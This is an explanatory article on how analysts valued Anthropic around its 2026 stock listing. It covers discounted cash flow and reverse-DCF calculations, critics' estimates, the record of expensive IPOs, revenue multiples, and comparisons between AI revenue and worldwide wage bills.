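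This calculation also assumes that growth drops to 3% immediately after 2030. Damodaran's forecast has six more years of rapid growth after 2030, so it requires less revenue in that year. If growth in his forecast is steady throughout, Anthropic's 2030 revenue is only $166 billion, which would put it in PitchBook's bear case. If Anthropic first meets its own 2028 forecast, its 2030 revenue is about $293 billion, in the base case.

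Applying a free cash flow margin of 32.5%, the middle of Rolfes's range, to that $293 billion values the company at about $690 billion with a 12% discount rate and about $1 trillion with Damodaran's 9.74%. The discount rate alone accounts for some $310 billion of the difference. The rest comes from growth after 2030, which also has to make up for Damodaran's lower margin. His margin is 20.6% after tax, even before any reinvestment, compared with the 30% to 35% that Rolfes allows.

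If PitchBook's calculation used Morningstar's forecast of $360 billion in revenue in 2031, with the same 32.5% margin, it would value Anthropic at about $760 billion, less than half of Morningstar's $1.7 trillion. Some of the difference between the published estimates is because Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion to about $68 billion between the two. But most of it must come from the discount rate and from assumptions about the years after 2031, because substituting Morningstar's revenue forecast closes so little of the gap.

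### Working back from the price

A reverse DCF starts from the price and works out what revenue and margin would justify it. The investor then only has to decide whether the required size is believable, rather than forecast how large Anthropic will become.

In his August slides, Damodaran calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to justify a price of $2 trillion, the figure then in the news. He assumed an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a 10% cost of capital. Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market took ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen.

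If Anthropic pays out no cash for ten years, an investor who puts in $2 trillion and requires 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or $5.19 trillion, at the end. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin gives a profit of $360 billion, so the company has to be worth $5.19 trillion / $360 billion, or about 14 times its profit, at that point.

After fifteen years the company has to be worth $8.35 trillion. Revenue of $2 trillion gives a profit of $600 billion, so the valuation is again about 14 times profit. The required revenue is about 60% higher than after ten years because the investor also wants a return for the extra five.

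In general:

Revenue needed = price × (1 + r)ⁿ / (after-tax margin × profit multiple)

The multiple of 14 is an assumption about the distant future. It is much lower than the 34 times past profit that Gerut reported for the average Nasdaq 100 company, but a mature company should have a lower multiple than one still growing fast. The terminal value formula gives almost exactly 14 with a 10% discount rate, 4% growth and a 20% return on new investment. If competition reduced that return to 10%, the multiple would fall to about 10, and Anthropic would need $1.7 trillion of revenue in ten years instead of $1.2 trillion.

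Chan Ahn, whose figures appear in an article from the broker Webull, calculated that the same $2 trillion price would require much less revenue, $725 billion by 2036. Ahn also used a 10% discount rate, but assumed a lower free cash flow margin of 25% and a higher valuation at the end of the forecast, 25 times free cash flow. The higher multiple more than offsets the lower margin. At a 13% discount rate, the required revenue rises to about $950 billion.

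In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would have to raise its gross margin from 44% to 70% to justify the $2 trillion price. The cost of serving customers would have to fall from 56 cents per dollar of revenue to 30. That is demanding, but investors can follow progress towards it every quarter, whereas they won't know 2036 revenue for a decade.

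Damodaran's October valuation assumes lower margins than his August calculation, which assumed 30% after tax. But it can also include the cash Anthropic already has and the cash the company generates before 2036. The same price therefore requires different amounts of revenue in the two calculations.

### How the value moves

The next table uses the rebuilt October valuation and changes its main inputs. The first row is the starting point.

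| Revenue in 2036 | Operating margin | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | 27.5% | 9.74% | $1.48tn |
| $1.5tn | 27.5% | 9.74% | $2.12tn |
| $500bn | 27.5% | 9.74% | $0.83tn |
| $200bn | 27.5% | 9.74% | $0.43tn |
| $1tn | 35% | 9.74% | $1.90tn |
| $1tn | 20% | 9.74% | $1.07tn |
| $1tn | 27.5% | 8% | $2.31tn |
| $1tn | 27.5% | 12% | $0.96tn |
| $500bn | 20% | 12% | $0.43tn |

Damodaran's best revenue case gives a value about five times that of the worst, even with the same margin and discount rate. The margin would probably be lower in the worst case, since the competition that held back sales would also push down prices. The discount rate matters nearly as much as a large change in revenue. With Damodaran's revenue and margin but PitchBook's 12% discount rate, the company is worth about what investors paid in May.

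Reinvestment has a smaller effect. If each dollar invested brought in only $1 of new revenue instead of $3, the value would fall from $1.48 trillion to about $1.16 trillion. This assumes the operating margin stays the same, though it could change because a company that owned more of its computers would pay less rent.

By December 4, Anthropic's share price implied a value of about $2.2 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which is about what the second row gives once the cash from the listing is added. At Damodaran's margin and discount rate, buyers were paying what Anthropic would be worth in his best case.

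A DCF is supposed to use the average of all outcomes, which can also differ from the main forecast. Damodaran says he valued Anthropic on what he sees as its most likely path. His worst revenue case gives a value $800 billion lower, and his best gives one only $500 billion higher. If the main case has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the average value is about $1.38 trillion, $100 billion less than the main case. The same weights give an average of $99 for Morningstar's three values per share, $7 more than its main forecast. The two analysts disagree about which way surprises are likely to go, but their headline figures don't show this.

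Khan also discusses a scenario that may lie outside all these cases, in which Anthropic's models become good enough at research to speed up their own improvement. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for safety, estimated in November that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Khan thinks even the $3.4 trillion case could be too low if such gains spread well beyond coding, but also that the scenario widens the range of outcomes in both directions. To include the scenario in a DCF, an analyst has to estimate its probability and cash flows.

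### What the view does not claim

People can value companies this way without believing their forecasts are accurate. Damodaran writes in his slides that he can't use his framework to determine whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, and that anyone who claims to know what is coming is "either ignorant or arrogant". The framework can still rule out some stories. If a price is reasonable only when one company's revenue exceeds a believable size for its whole market, the price is too high, whatever the exact forecast.

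Phalippou thinks the inputs are too uncertain even for that. Analysts can also adjust their assumptions until the answer looks sensible. Anthropic was trading privately at about $1.4 trillion when Damodaran valued it at $1.48 trillion, and Morningstar's estimate of $1.7 trillion was also fairly close. The inputs could support anything from $0.4 trillion to more than $2 trillion, so the market price probably influenced the analysts' choices.

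But a discounted cash flow (DCF) estimate can be far below the market price. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share. Morningstar's *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (2026) valued it at $63 a share, or about $830 billion in total. The estimate weighted several scenarios by probability, with a 7% chance for the most optimistic, in which data centers in orbit succeed at a large scale. Morningstar's earlier *When Unicorns Fly* also used a DCF and valued SpaceX at $780 billion, about 48% below its private valuation at the time.

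The view concerns what a company's owners will eventually receive, not whether its price will soon move towards the forecast value. For years, investors may keep paying more than the company's cash flows justify, and someone who sells early can miss large gains.

The same forecast can lead to opposite advice at different prices. Morningstar valued Anthropic at $92 a share, 24% above the middle of the price range announced in November, and Khan called the shares undervalued. They opened above $100 on the first day of trading, and Khan left the estimate unchanged. By that estimate, the price of about $120 on December 4 was 30% too high.

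## The view that current revenue shows the price is too high

In 2026, published forecasts for Anthropic supported values from $180 billion, in PitchBook's most pessimistic case, to $3.4 trillion, in Morningstar's most optimistic one. Because this range is so wide, some investors set forecasts aside and start from current revenue. *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 at about $35.3 billion. At $1.5 trillion, roughly its fully diluted valuation at the listing, buyers paid $42.50 for every dollar of that revenue.

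Current revenue justifies only a small part of that price. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter run rate of $68 billion a year forever, and it earned 25% of that after tax, a far better margin than it has had so far, it would make $17 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth $170 billion. Even after adding about $250 billion of cash, including the money from the listing, only growth can justify the remaining $1 trillion-plus of the price. In *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, the economist Brannon (2026) argued in May that the valuation assumed a level of performance that even successful technology companies rarely reach.

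Sceptics also doubt that current revenue is secure. 虎嗅网's *史上最大、最荒谬的IPO来了* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with Workday, a software company whose customers mostly sign three- to five-year contracts that they can't cancel. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage or by the month.

Anthropic also has to keep replacing its products. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Armstrong thinks AI labs resemble film studios, whose success depends on their next release. Short contracts let customers leave, but so far spending has mostly risen. The business customers that Anthropic tracks were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier.

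### New Constructs' estimate

On October 6, New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, gave one of the lowest estimates of Anthropic's value. It used a reverse DCF to work out what would justify a $2 trillion price, according to *Research firm calls Anthropic the ‘most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic would need an after-tax operating margin of 10% immediately and for the next decade, and its revenue would have to grow by 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and then 56% a year until 2035.

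That growth would take revenue to $3.6 trillion, about 1.4 times the recent yearly revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle combined. After-tax operating profit would be $358 billion, about twice Nvidia's.

The revenue figure is high mainly because of the low assumed margin. At the after-tax margin of about 20.6% in Damodaran's October valuation, Anthropic could earn $358 billion on revenue of $1.7 trillion. The profit figure is more robust, since Damodaran's August calculation for the same $2 trillion price required $360 billion. He and New Constructs therefore agree almost exactly on how much Anthropic would have to earn, but disagree on how likely it is to do so.

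New Constructs also valued Anthropic in two less favourable scenarios. If revenue grows by 36% a year from 2028, the company is worth $1.1 trillion today. If revenue grows by 20% a year and margins gradually improve to 20%, it is worth $144 billion today. In that second scenario, Anthropic earns $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta earned in the past year.

The $144 billion valuation seems too low even for the scenario it is based on. A company that earns $89 billion in 2035 would be worth about $1.25 trillion that year at 14 times profit, the multiple behind Damodaran's August calculation. Discounted at 10% a year, that is about $530 billion today. The same rough calculation gives $2.1 trillion for the scenario that New Constructs values at $2 trillion, so the method is roughly right. The difference between $530 billion and $144 billion probably comes from losses and investment in the years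 before margins recover.

Anthropic's later figures make heavy early losses less likely. New Constructs worked from the 2025 operating margin, −175%, and leaked details of the prospectus. The full prospectus showed an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*, which is a margin of −4%. (The loss of more than $8 billion in the Chinese report on Damodaran's valuation is the net loss without the $72 billion accounting charge, so it also counts items outside the operating business.)

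New Constructs also objects more broadly that cheap open models will prevent companies with closed models from making money. Open models were reducing the price of running AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year, according to Fortune (2026). If that continues and Anthropic has to match the price cuts, it could meet a revenue forecast without making much profit.

The firm's founder, David Trainer, has a reputation for criticising new listings. In 2019 New Constructs gave the office-sharing company WeWork the same "most ridiculous" title, and six weeks later WeWork withdrew its listing, according to 凤凰网's *2万亿估值还是1500亿？* (2026). Private investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. New Constructs was right about WeWork, but a firm that criticises many listings will be right about some of them, and WeWork's failure is weak evidence about an AI lab.

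### Profit and costs

In Shao's article, Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says Anthropic needs a path to at least $100 billion in yearly after-tax profit to justify a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Only a handful of companies, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, have ever earned that much. Even that figure may be too low, because at 14 times profit, $100 billion supports a $1.4 trillion price only if the profit arrives almost at once. If it takes ten years and investors want a 10% annual return in the meantime, Anthropic needs about $260 billion in yearly profit.

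The third quarter didn't bring that profit any closer. Revenue rose by nearly 47% from the previous quarter, but spending on computing power and infrastructure rose by about 77%, to $9.9 billion. This spending went from about 48% of revenue to 58%. Roughly half of the spending was for short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity ordered 12 to 18 months ahead. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Shao that the pressure on margins had come sooner than expected.

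Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, a research group, gave Shao a more favourable interpretation. Labs can charge premium prices for the best models, so it can be rational to overpay for computing power to reach a new capability first. If the short-term purchases were a response to unexpected demand, the extra cost is partly a result of growth. In that case, the share of revenue spent on computing should fall again once cheaper capacity arrives, which investors can check in later quarters.

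### How expensive listings have done

Ritter's records of US listings since 1980 include 4,110 by companies with substantial sales, of which only 14 were priced at more than 40 times the past year's revenue. Their shares rose by an average of 35.4% on the first day, but 12 of the 14 trailed the market over the next three years, according to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026). Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) reports that the group trailed the market by 15.4%, while cheaper listings beat it.

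According to its notes, Charles Schwab's chart measures returns from the first day's closing price, but the offer price fits Ritter's own tables better as the starting point. In Ritter (2026), *Initial Public Offerings*, companies with more than $100 million of sales trailed the market by 2.8% measured from the first close and beat it by 13.6% measured from the offer price. The 2.8% shortfall would be impossible if all but 14 expensive listings had beaten the market from the close.

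This matters because most people can't buy at the offer price. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* gives a much worse result for shares priced above 40 times sales, apparently by using the first closing price to sort companies. These shares jumped 93.6% on the first day, then lost 44.8% over three years and finished 58.5 percentage points behind the market.

Fourteen companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. About three quarters of the 50 highest-valued listings of the past five years had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to a Reuters analysis published by Daily Sabah in May 2026. If that is the normal rate for prominent listings, at least 12 out of 14 would trail the index by chance about 28% of the time. Many of the expensive listings may also date from around 2000, when the median technology company listed at 31.7 times sales, compared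 with 6.2 times from 1980 to 2025, so one crash could account for much of the poor record.

Being large or in technology was not in itself a bad sign. Leaving out 1999 and 2000, Ritter found that technology companies with more than $100 million of sales beat the market by 13.7 percentage points over three years, even measured from the first day's closing price. Those without profits beat it by 11.1 points.

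It is also unclear whether Anthropic belongs in the most expensive group. Ritter calculates multiples using only existing shares, and on that basis Anthropic listed at $1.11 trillion, or 31 times its past year's revenue. The fully diluted multiple was 42. Ritter acknowledges that counting only existing shares understates the value of companies whose employees hold many valuable options, so 42 may be the fairer figure. By December 4, the share price had risen to about 45 times revenue even counting only existing shares.

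The record gives sceptics some support, but much less than it would take to justify New Constructs' lowest estimate. Investors who bought the 14 expensive listings at the offer price ended up 15% behind the market on average. Shares in a company worth 93% less than its price would have to do far worse than that.

### Which revenue to use

虎嗅网 notes that the same $2 trillion price was about 31 times Anthropic's July run rate and more than 430 times its 2025 revenue. The gap between the two multiples is nearly as wide at $1.5 trillion.

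| Revenue figure | Amount | Multiple at $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.59bn | 327 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3bn | 42.5 |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | About $50bn | 30 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8bn | 22 |
| Middle of Anthropic's forecast for 2028 | $195bn | 7.7 |

The twelve-month figure is standard, and Ritter's comparison requires it because he used it for every other company. But it includes the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's sales were only about $2 billion, an eighth of what they were three quarters later. For a company with steady sales, all the rows would be almost the same. Because Anthropic's sales grew so fast, the choice of row can make the company look twice or half as expensive, even to people who agree on all the facts.

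Tunguz argues that investors price fast-growing companies on the next twelve months' revenue. When Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion, he estimated that it was priced at 17 times that forward revenue, compared with 49 times for Palantir. His estimates also show how hard it is to infer actual revenue from a run rate. He estimated that Anthropic had made about $20 billion of sales over the past year, but figures from the prospectus imply only about $9 billion for the twelve months to March 2026. His forecast of about $50 billion for the next twelve months now looks too low, since Anthropic took in $28.5 billion in the following two quarters alone.

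### Where a multiple comes from

Ritter told 24/7 Wall St.'s *Top IPO Expert* (2026) that price to sales is his main measure, but he added that investors were valuing SpaceX on "what could be". A short derivation shows how much of a revenue multiple depends on the future.

Call the company's yearly revenue today S. After N years, revenue has grown by a factor of G. The company keeps a share m of it as after-tax profit, and investors at that point pay k times the profit. The company is then worth S × G × m × k. Discounting this by N years gives its value today, and dividing by S gives the multiple:

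Revenue multiple today = G × m × k / (1 + r)ᴺ

The formula ignores any cash shareholders receive before year N, so it suits a company that puts all its profit into growth.

Suppose two companies each have $100 of revenue, and investors require a 10% annual return. The first has a 25% after-tax margin, never grows and pays out its $25 of profit every year. Those payments are worth $25 / 0.10, or $250, so a fair price is 2.5 times revenue.

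The second company reinvests all its profit and increases its revenue tenfold in ten years, about 26% a year. It then has revenue of $1,000 and, at the same margin, profit of $250. If investors pay 16 times profit, it is worth $4,000. The terminal value formula gives a multiple of about 16 for a company that grows by 5% a year and earns 20% on new investment. Discounted at 10% a year for ten years, $4,000 is worth $1,542 today, so a fair price is about 15 times current revenue. The second company costs six times as much per dollar of revenue as the first, but both investments return 10% a year.

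| Revenue growth over ten years | After-tax margin | Final profit multiple | Fair revenue multiple today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25% | 16 | 4.6 |
| Tenfold | 25% | 16 | 15.4 |
| Tenfold | 10% | 16 | 6.2 |
| Tenfold | 25% | 10 | 9.6 |
| Thirtyfold | 25% | 16 | 46.3 |

Halving the growth factor, the margin or the final multiple halves the fair price. A company can be overpriced at 10 times revenue or cheap at 40 times, so the ratio alone can't show whether the price is too high. Ritter's data are more useful because they test whether people who paid high multiples tended to expect too much.

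### Amazon and Cisco

In March 2000 Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks, was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth more than $500 billion, or over 35 times its sales for the past year. Amazon had reached about 30 times sales at its peak the previous December. The two were almost equally expensive by this ratio alone, and Cisco, unlike Amazon, was already making large profits.

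Cisco's business did well over the next ten years. Its revenue grew about 2.7 times, to $40 billion, and it kept about 19% of that as profit. But with a final multiple of 16, the formula gives a fair price in 2000 of only about 3 times revenue. Cisco's shares didn't close above their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value by the autumn of 2001 and took until 2009 to pass their old peak. By then revenue had grown about twentyfold, but the profit margin was still below 4%. A final multiple of 16 times profit would therefore have justified a 1999 price of less than 5 times revenue. Investors in 2009 were paying more than 60 times profit because they expected much more growth and better margins. They were right. By April 2026 Amazon was worth $2.9 trillion, according to Avantis Investors' *Beyond the Hype* (2026). A share bought at the 1999 peak had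 risen roughly fiftyfold.

Revenue multiples were also a poor guide to how other famous listings would perform. Facebook listed in 2012 at 28 times its past year's revenue and Alibaba in 2014 at 19.8 times, according to Buntz (2026), *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*. Facebook's shares fell by more than half in four months, but the company, now Meta, is worth about fourteen times its listing valuation. Alibaba's shares, which listed at the lower multiple, have only doubled, while the S&P 500 has returned more than 300%.

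People remember Amazon because it survived, but investors in 1999 could have chosen many internet companies that didn't. Amazon was also small when it listed in 1997, valued at only $438 million, although its multiple of 27.8 times revenue was close to Anthropic's basic multiple. A fiftyfold gain from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth $75 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly economic output. Anthropic's shareholders can still do well, but they can't expect Amazon's returns.

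### Growth that buyers have already paid for

At a price of $1.5 trillion, a reverse DCF with a 25% after-tax margin, a final multiple of 16 and a 10% discount rate requires revenue of about $973 billion in ten years, close to the $1 trillion in Damodaran's forecast.

The sales target is $973 billion whether the price is compared with past revenue or the run rate. The price is 42.5 times the last twelve months' revenue of $35.3 billion, which would have to grow 27.6-fold to reach the target. It is 22 times the annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, which would have to grow 14.3-fold. The second multiple is lower because sales have already grown part of the way to the target.

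If Anthropic meets the target, its shareholders earn 10% a year. They earn more only if revenue, margins or the final multiple exceed the assumptions behind the price. By December 4 the fully diluted valuation was about $2.2 trillion, and the required revenue had risen to $1.43 trillion.

Investors can therefore lose money on a company that grows very fast. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold from $35.3 billion over ten years, with the same margin and final multiple, the company would be worth $1.41 trillion. Someone who had invested at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would have lost 6%.

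## The view that the wage bill is the right yardstick

To justify a price of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $973 billion ten years from now. That is roughly what the world spends on software in a year, so some investors look to wages as the source of that revenue instead. The wage bill, the total that employers pay a group of workers in a year, is many times larger than the software market.

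Optimists treat wages as a market so large that a trillion-dollar valuation looks cheap beside it. Sceptics use the same comparison to argue that investment in AI can pay off only if AI replaces workers on a huge scale.

### Wages as the market

Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* made the optimistic case in the spring of 2026. Software companies usually charge per employee, so their sales depend on how many people their customers employ. Anthropic charges mainly for the amount of text and code its models process. Trefis argues that when a bank uses Claude to examine a takeover target, the right comparison is with the pay of the professionals who would otherwise do the work. The bank can also use far more AI from one month to the next without hiring anyone.

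In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market (TAM) was more than $30 trillion. A TAM is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic based the figure on all the work that AI models could complete, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC explains the reasoning in Nolan's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (2026). If Claude can write code from start to finish, he says, its TAM is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

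The Journal's figure came from people familiar with the company's plans. As of mid-September, Anthropic had still not explained how it calculated the number, according to *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (陆, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check which jobs and countries the figure covered, or whether Anthropic assumed AI would do all or only part of the work.

SpaceX had put a similar figure, $28.5 trillion, in its filing in May, including $26.5 trillion for AI. A market estimate in a filing can have legal consequences. Sahoo (2026) recounts in *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* that the US securities regulator fined the biotech company Zymergen $30 million in 2024 for misleading investors, partly over a market estimate of about $1 billion.

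Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion claim absurd because the US economy's yearly output is only $32.5 trillion. But Anthropic sells worldwide, and the world's output is about $120 trillion. Employers might well spend a quarter of that on work that AI could do. The larger problem is that the claim counts the wages employers pay now, while a total addressable market (TAM) is supposed to be what they would pay the AI company. The two are equal only if customers pay as much for AI as they paid their workers, and then they would have little reason to switch.

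The capture rate is the AI company's revenue from a piece of work as a share of what people were paid to do it. If AI could do work that costs $30 trillion a year and the capture rate were 20%, the total addressable market (TAM) would be $6 trillion. Damodaran reaches a similar figure by a different method. Speaking about SpaceX in June, he said he would accept an AI market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion (excessreturnspod, *Full Transcript*). In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he called an estimate of $22 trillion for xAI "more hallucination than estimate".

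Roger Montgomery's *A value investor's framework for AI* describes how Damodaran sizes the market. Damodaran starts with the $65 trillion that listed companies worldwide spent on operating costs in 2025. AI can't replace raw materials such as rubber or wheat, so he focuses on labor costs. The industries that can adopt AI soonest, such as software and finance, account for less than a fifth of the $65 trillion, or under $13 trillion. His estimates of the AI market range from under $1 trillion, if AI remains a basic tool in a few industries, to more than $10 trillion, if it replaces workers broadly around the world. The $65 trillion is not a strict ceiling, because it excludes the payrolls of governments and private companies. Even so, $30 trillion of revenue is three times the $10 trillion at which his most optimistic range begins.

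A huge TAM can also make an ambitious plan seem modest. Sahoo points out that Anthropic's 2028 forecast of about $195 billion is only 0.65% of $30 trillion, and few people would call that share unreasonable. But to meet the forecast, the company would have to roughly quadruple its 2026 revenue in two years. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the TAM as a kind of mission statement and build their own cash-flow models, while small investors are more likely to take it literally.

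### Wages as a warning

The sceptical argument starts from what investors have to get back. *From Here to Eternity*, in the newsletter corpwaters, applies it to data centers rather than to the valuation of a lab. It puts spending on data centers at about $600 billion a year and the cost of an average worker at $70,000, so AI would have to eliminate 8.6 million jobs to break even. A good profit would require twice as much value, or about 17 million jobs. It notes that no earlier technology has met such a standard.

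On this view, job replacement is the only payoff large enough. If AI only helps people work faster, competitors will soon offer the same help for almost nothing. But a company that no longer needs a worker saves an entire salary.

The job numbers are too low if replacement is the only source of revenue. An employer that saves $70,000 in salary and pays $70,000 for AI gains nothing. If AI suppliers captured 20% of the salary saved, they would receive $14,000 per job, and $600 billion of revenue would require replacing about 43 million jobs.

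Competition also weakens the argument. A reader commented under the article that rivals could take less than a year to copy an AI that replaces a worker, and then sell it cheaply too. If competition drives the price of a helpful tool to nearly zero, it would probably do the same to the price of a replacement. A supplier that can protect the price of a replacement may also be able to protect the price of a tool, and then it doesn't need to eliminate jobs to earn money.

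Some investors see the same scenario as good news. Business Today (2026) contrasts a tool that makes a worker 20% more productive, and so earns its seller only a fraction of the worker's salary, with a system that does the whole task. Replacement on that scale would open a market of several trillion dollars. Damodaran's slides link the largest AI markets to the greatest loss of well-paid jobs. He expects political resistance in that case, including rules that would make employers keep paying dismissed workers for a time. Such rules would reduce what employers gain from replacing workers, and so what they will pay for the AI.

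### How large the wage bill is

US employers pay workers about $13.5 trillion a year, a figure Miessler (2025), in *The Bubble Is Labor*, credits to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Damodaran puts total US compensation at about $13 trillion, so the total is fairly reliable. The amount paid to knowledge workers, who mainly handle information, depends on who is counted. Miessler puts it at $9 trillion, while Damodaran estimates that high-income knowledge workers receive about half of US compensation, or $6.5 trillion.

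Worldwide figures are much less certain. Miessler first estimated that knowledge workers are paid $70 trillion a year, which would be nearly 60% of everything the world produces, and two days later cut the estimate to $40 trillion.

Miessler thinks that companies have only ever hired people because their owners couldn't do all the work themselves. He argues that, given what companies pay for knowledge work, investing "a few tens of trillions" to do without employees looks sensible. This compares a one-time investment with a yearly saving. If employers invested $20 trillion and saved $40 trillion a year, they would recover their money in six months. But suppose AI could do only a tenth of the work, and running it cost half as much as the wages it replaced. The saving would then be $2 trillion a year, a respectable but unexceptional return of 10%. Either way, much of the saving could go to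 employers and their customers rather than to AI labs.

### From a valuation to displaced work

Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion at its listing was about 11% of the annual US wage bill. But a valuation is a stock, measured at one point in time, and wages are a flow, measured over a year. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI has to replace a ninth of American workers to justify the price, or that the price is low because it equals less than six weeks of American pay.

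A fair comparison requires converting the valuation into a yearly amount. If the cash flow stays level forever, investors who pay $1.5 trillion and require a 10% return need $150 billion a year, which is only 1.1% of the wage bill.

Anthropic can't pay its investors everything it collects from customers. If a quarter of its revenue becomes free cash flow, it needs $600 billion of revenue, or 4.4% of the wage bill, to produce $150 billion of free cash flow.

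Customers pay less for the AI than they paid people for the same work. At a capture rate of 20%, $600 billion of revenue corresponds to work for which people earned $3 trillion, or 22% of the wage bill, twice the original 11%.

The whole calculation fits in one line:

Share of wage bill displaced = valuation × (r − g) / (margin × capture rate × wage bill)

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate, and the margin is free cash flow as a share of revenue. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time for a $1.5 trillion company that sells only in the US.

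| Assumptions | Cash flow needed | Revenue | Pay for the work displaced | Share of US wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, 25% margin, 20% capture rate | $150bn | $600bn | $3.0tn | 22% |
| Capture rate of 50% | $150bn | $600bn | $1.2tn | 9% |
| Capture rate of 10% | $150bn | $600bn | $6.0tn | 44% |
| Margin of 15% | $150bn | $1,000bn | $5.0tn | 37% |
| Cash flow grows by 4% a year | $90bn | $360bn | $1.8tn | 13% |

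The raw ratio of 11% is too low in four of these cases and too high in the other. It would be exactly right, by coincidence, with no growth, a margin of 25% and a capture rate of 40%, because the margin times the capture rate would then equal the 10% return. The capture rate has the widest plausible range of these inputs, and the evidence on it is thin, so it needs separate treatment.

陆 illustrates why the AI lab's share could be low. Suppose a company used to pay people $100 for a task and AI reduces the cost to $60. The lab doesn't automatically receive the $40 saving. The company might keep $20 as profit, while the cloud provider and the firm that built the application might get $5 each. Competition would pass some of the rest on to the company's customers. 陆 also expects that the lab's share may shrink as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, since a product that every business uses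 could be sold like electricity, in large amounts at a low price.

Accounting also affects the measured capture rate. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost, according to Sahoo. OpenAI records only the part it keeps from sales through Microsoft. Two labs could earn the same amount from the same work and report different capture rates. The lab with the higher rate would also report a lower margin, so the two differences cancel out if both numbers come from the same company.

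#### A company that is still growing

The first row of the table assumes that Anthropic already produces $150 billion of free cash flow a year. It produces far less, so investors are waiting for larger amounts later. The reverse DCF, which accounts for that delay, gave a revenue figure of $973 billion. At a 20% capture rate, that revenue corresponds to work that would cost $4.9 trillion a year by then.

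The wage bill would also be larger by then. If US pay grows by 4% a year, it will reach $20 trillion in ten years, and $4.9 trillion would be 24% of that. This is close to the 22% in the simple version because growth in wages roughly offsets growth in the company. If pay grew by only 2% a year, the share would be 30%.

#### A company that sells worldwide

Comparing global revenue with US wages alone makes the requirement look too severe. If Miessler's figure of $40 trillion for knowledge work worldwide also grows by 4% a year, it will reach $59 trillion in ten years, and the required $4.9 trillion in revenue would be about 8% of that.

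Lower wages abroad complicate this. Suppose a lab charges $20 for a task that costs $100 in the US and $30 in a poorer country. Its capture rate is 20% in the US and 67% in the poorer country. The lab earns the same $20 from each task but displaces much less pay abroad. Worldwide sales therefore reduce the share of pay that AI has to displace, but not the number of tasks it has to take over, unless the lab can charge more for each one. The foreign customer also has less reason to switch, saving only $10 compared with $80 for the American one.

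Damodaran sees a similar limit for the most powerful AI. He said in June that it can replace a person, but at its current cost this saves money only if the person is something like a consultant earning $1 million. Labs would have to make powerful models much cheaper to run to compete for the wages of lower-paid workers.

### When the price of work falls

The calculation so far is based on a fixed amount of work. But if AI makes a task much cheaper, employers will probably buy more of it. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

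With a constant elasticity e, total spending changes as follows:

New spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − e)

Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to review a contract, and its clients order 100 reviews a year, for a total of $100,000. AI then reduces the price by 80%, to $200. If the elasticity is 1.5, the clients order about 1,118 reviews and spend $224,000, more than twice as much as before. They might start checking every routine contract they used to sign unread. If the elasticity is 0.5, they order about 224 reviews and spend $45,000.

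The effect on the wage comparison is large. Suppose AI takes over all work of a certain kind at a fifth of the old price, and the lab receives everything customers pay. The last column shows how much people used to earn from that work if the lab's revenue from it is now $600 billion.

| Elasticity | Amount of work bought | Total spending | Original pay for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as before | 20% of before | $3.0tn |
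| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% of before | $1.3tn |
| 1 | 5 times | Same as before | $0.6tn |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.2 times | $0.27tn |

The earlier figure of $3 trillion, or 22% of US pay, corresponds to the first row, in which clients order no extra reviews. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same revenue could come from work that used to pay people only 2% of the US wage bill. Customers might therefore spend more than the old wages, and sceptics who treat those wages as a ceiling can overstate how many jobs a given revenue requires.

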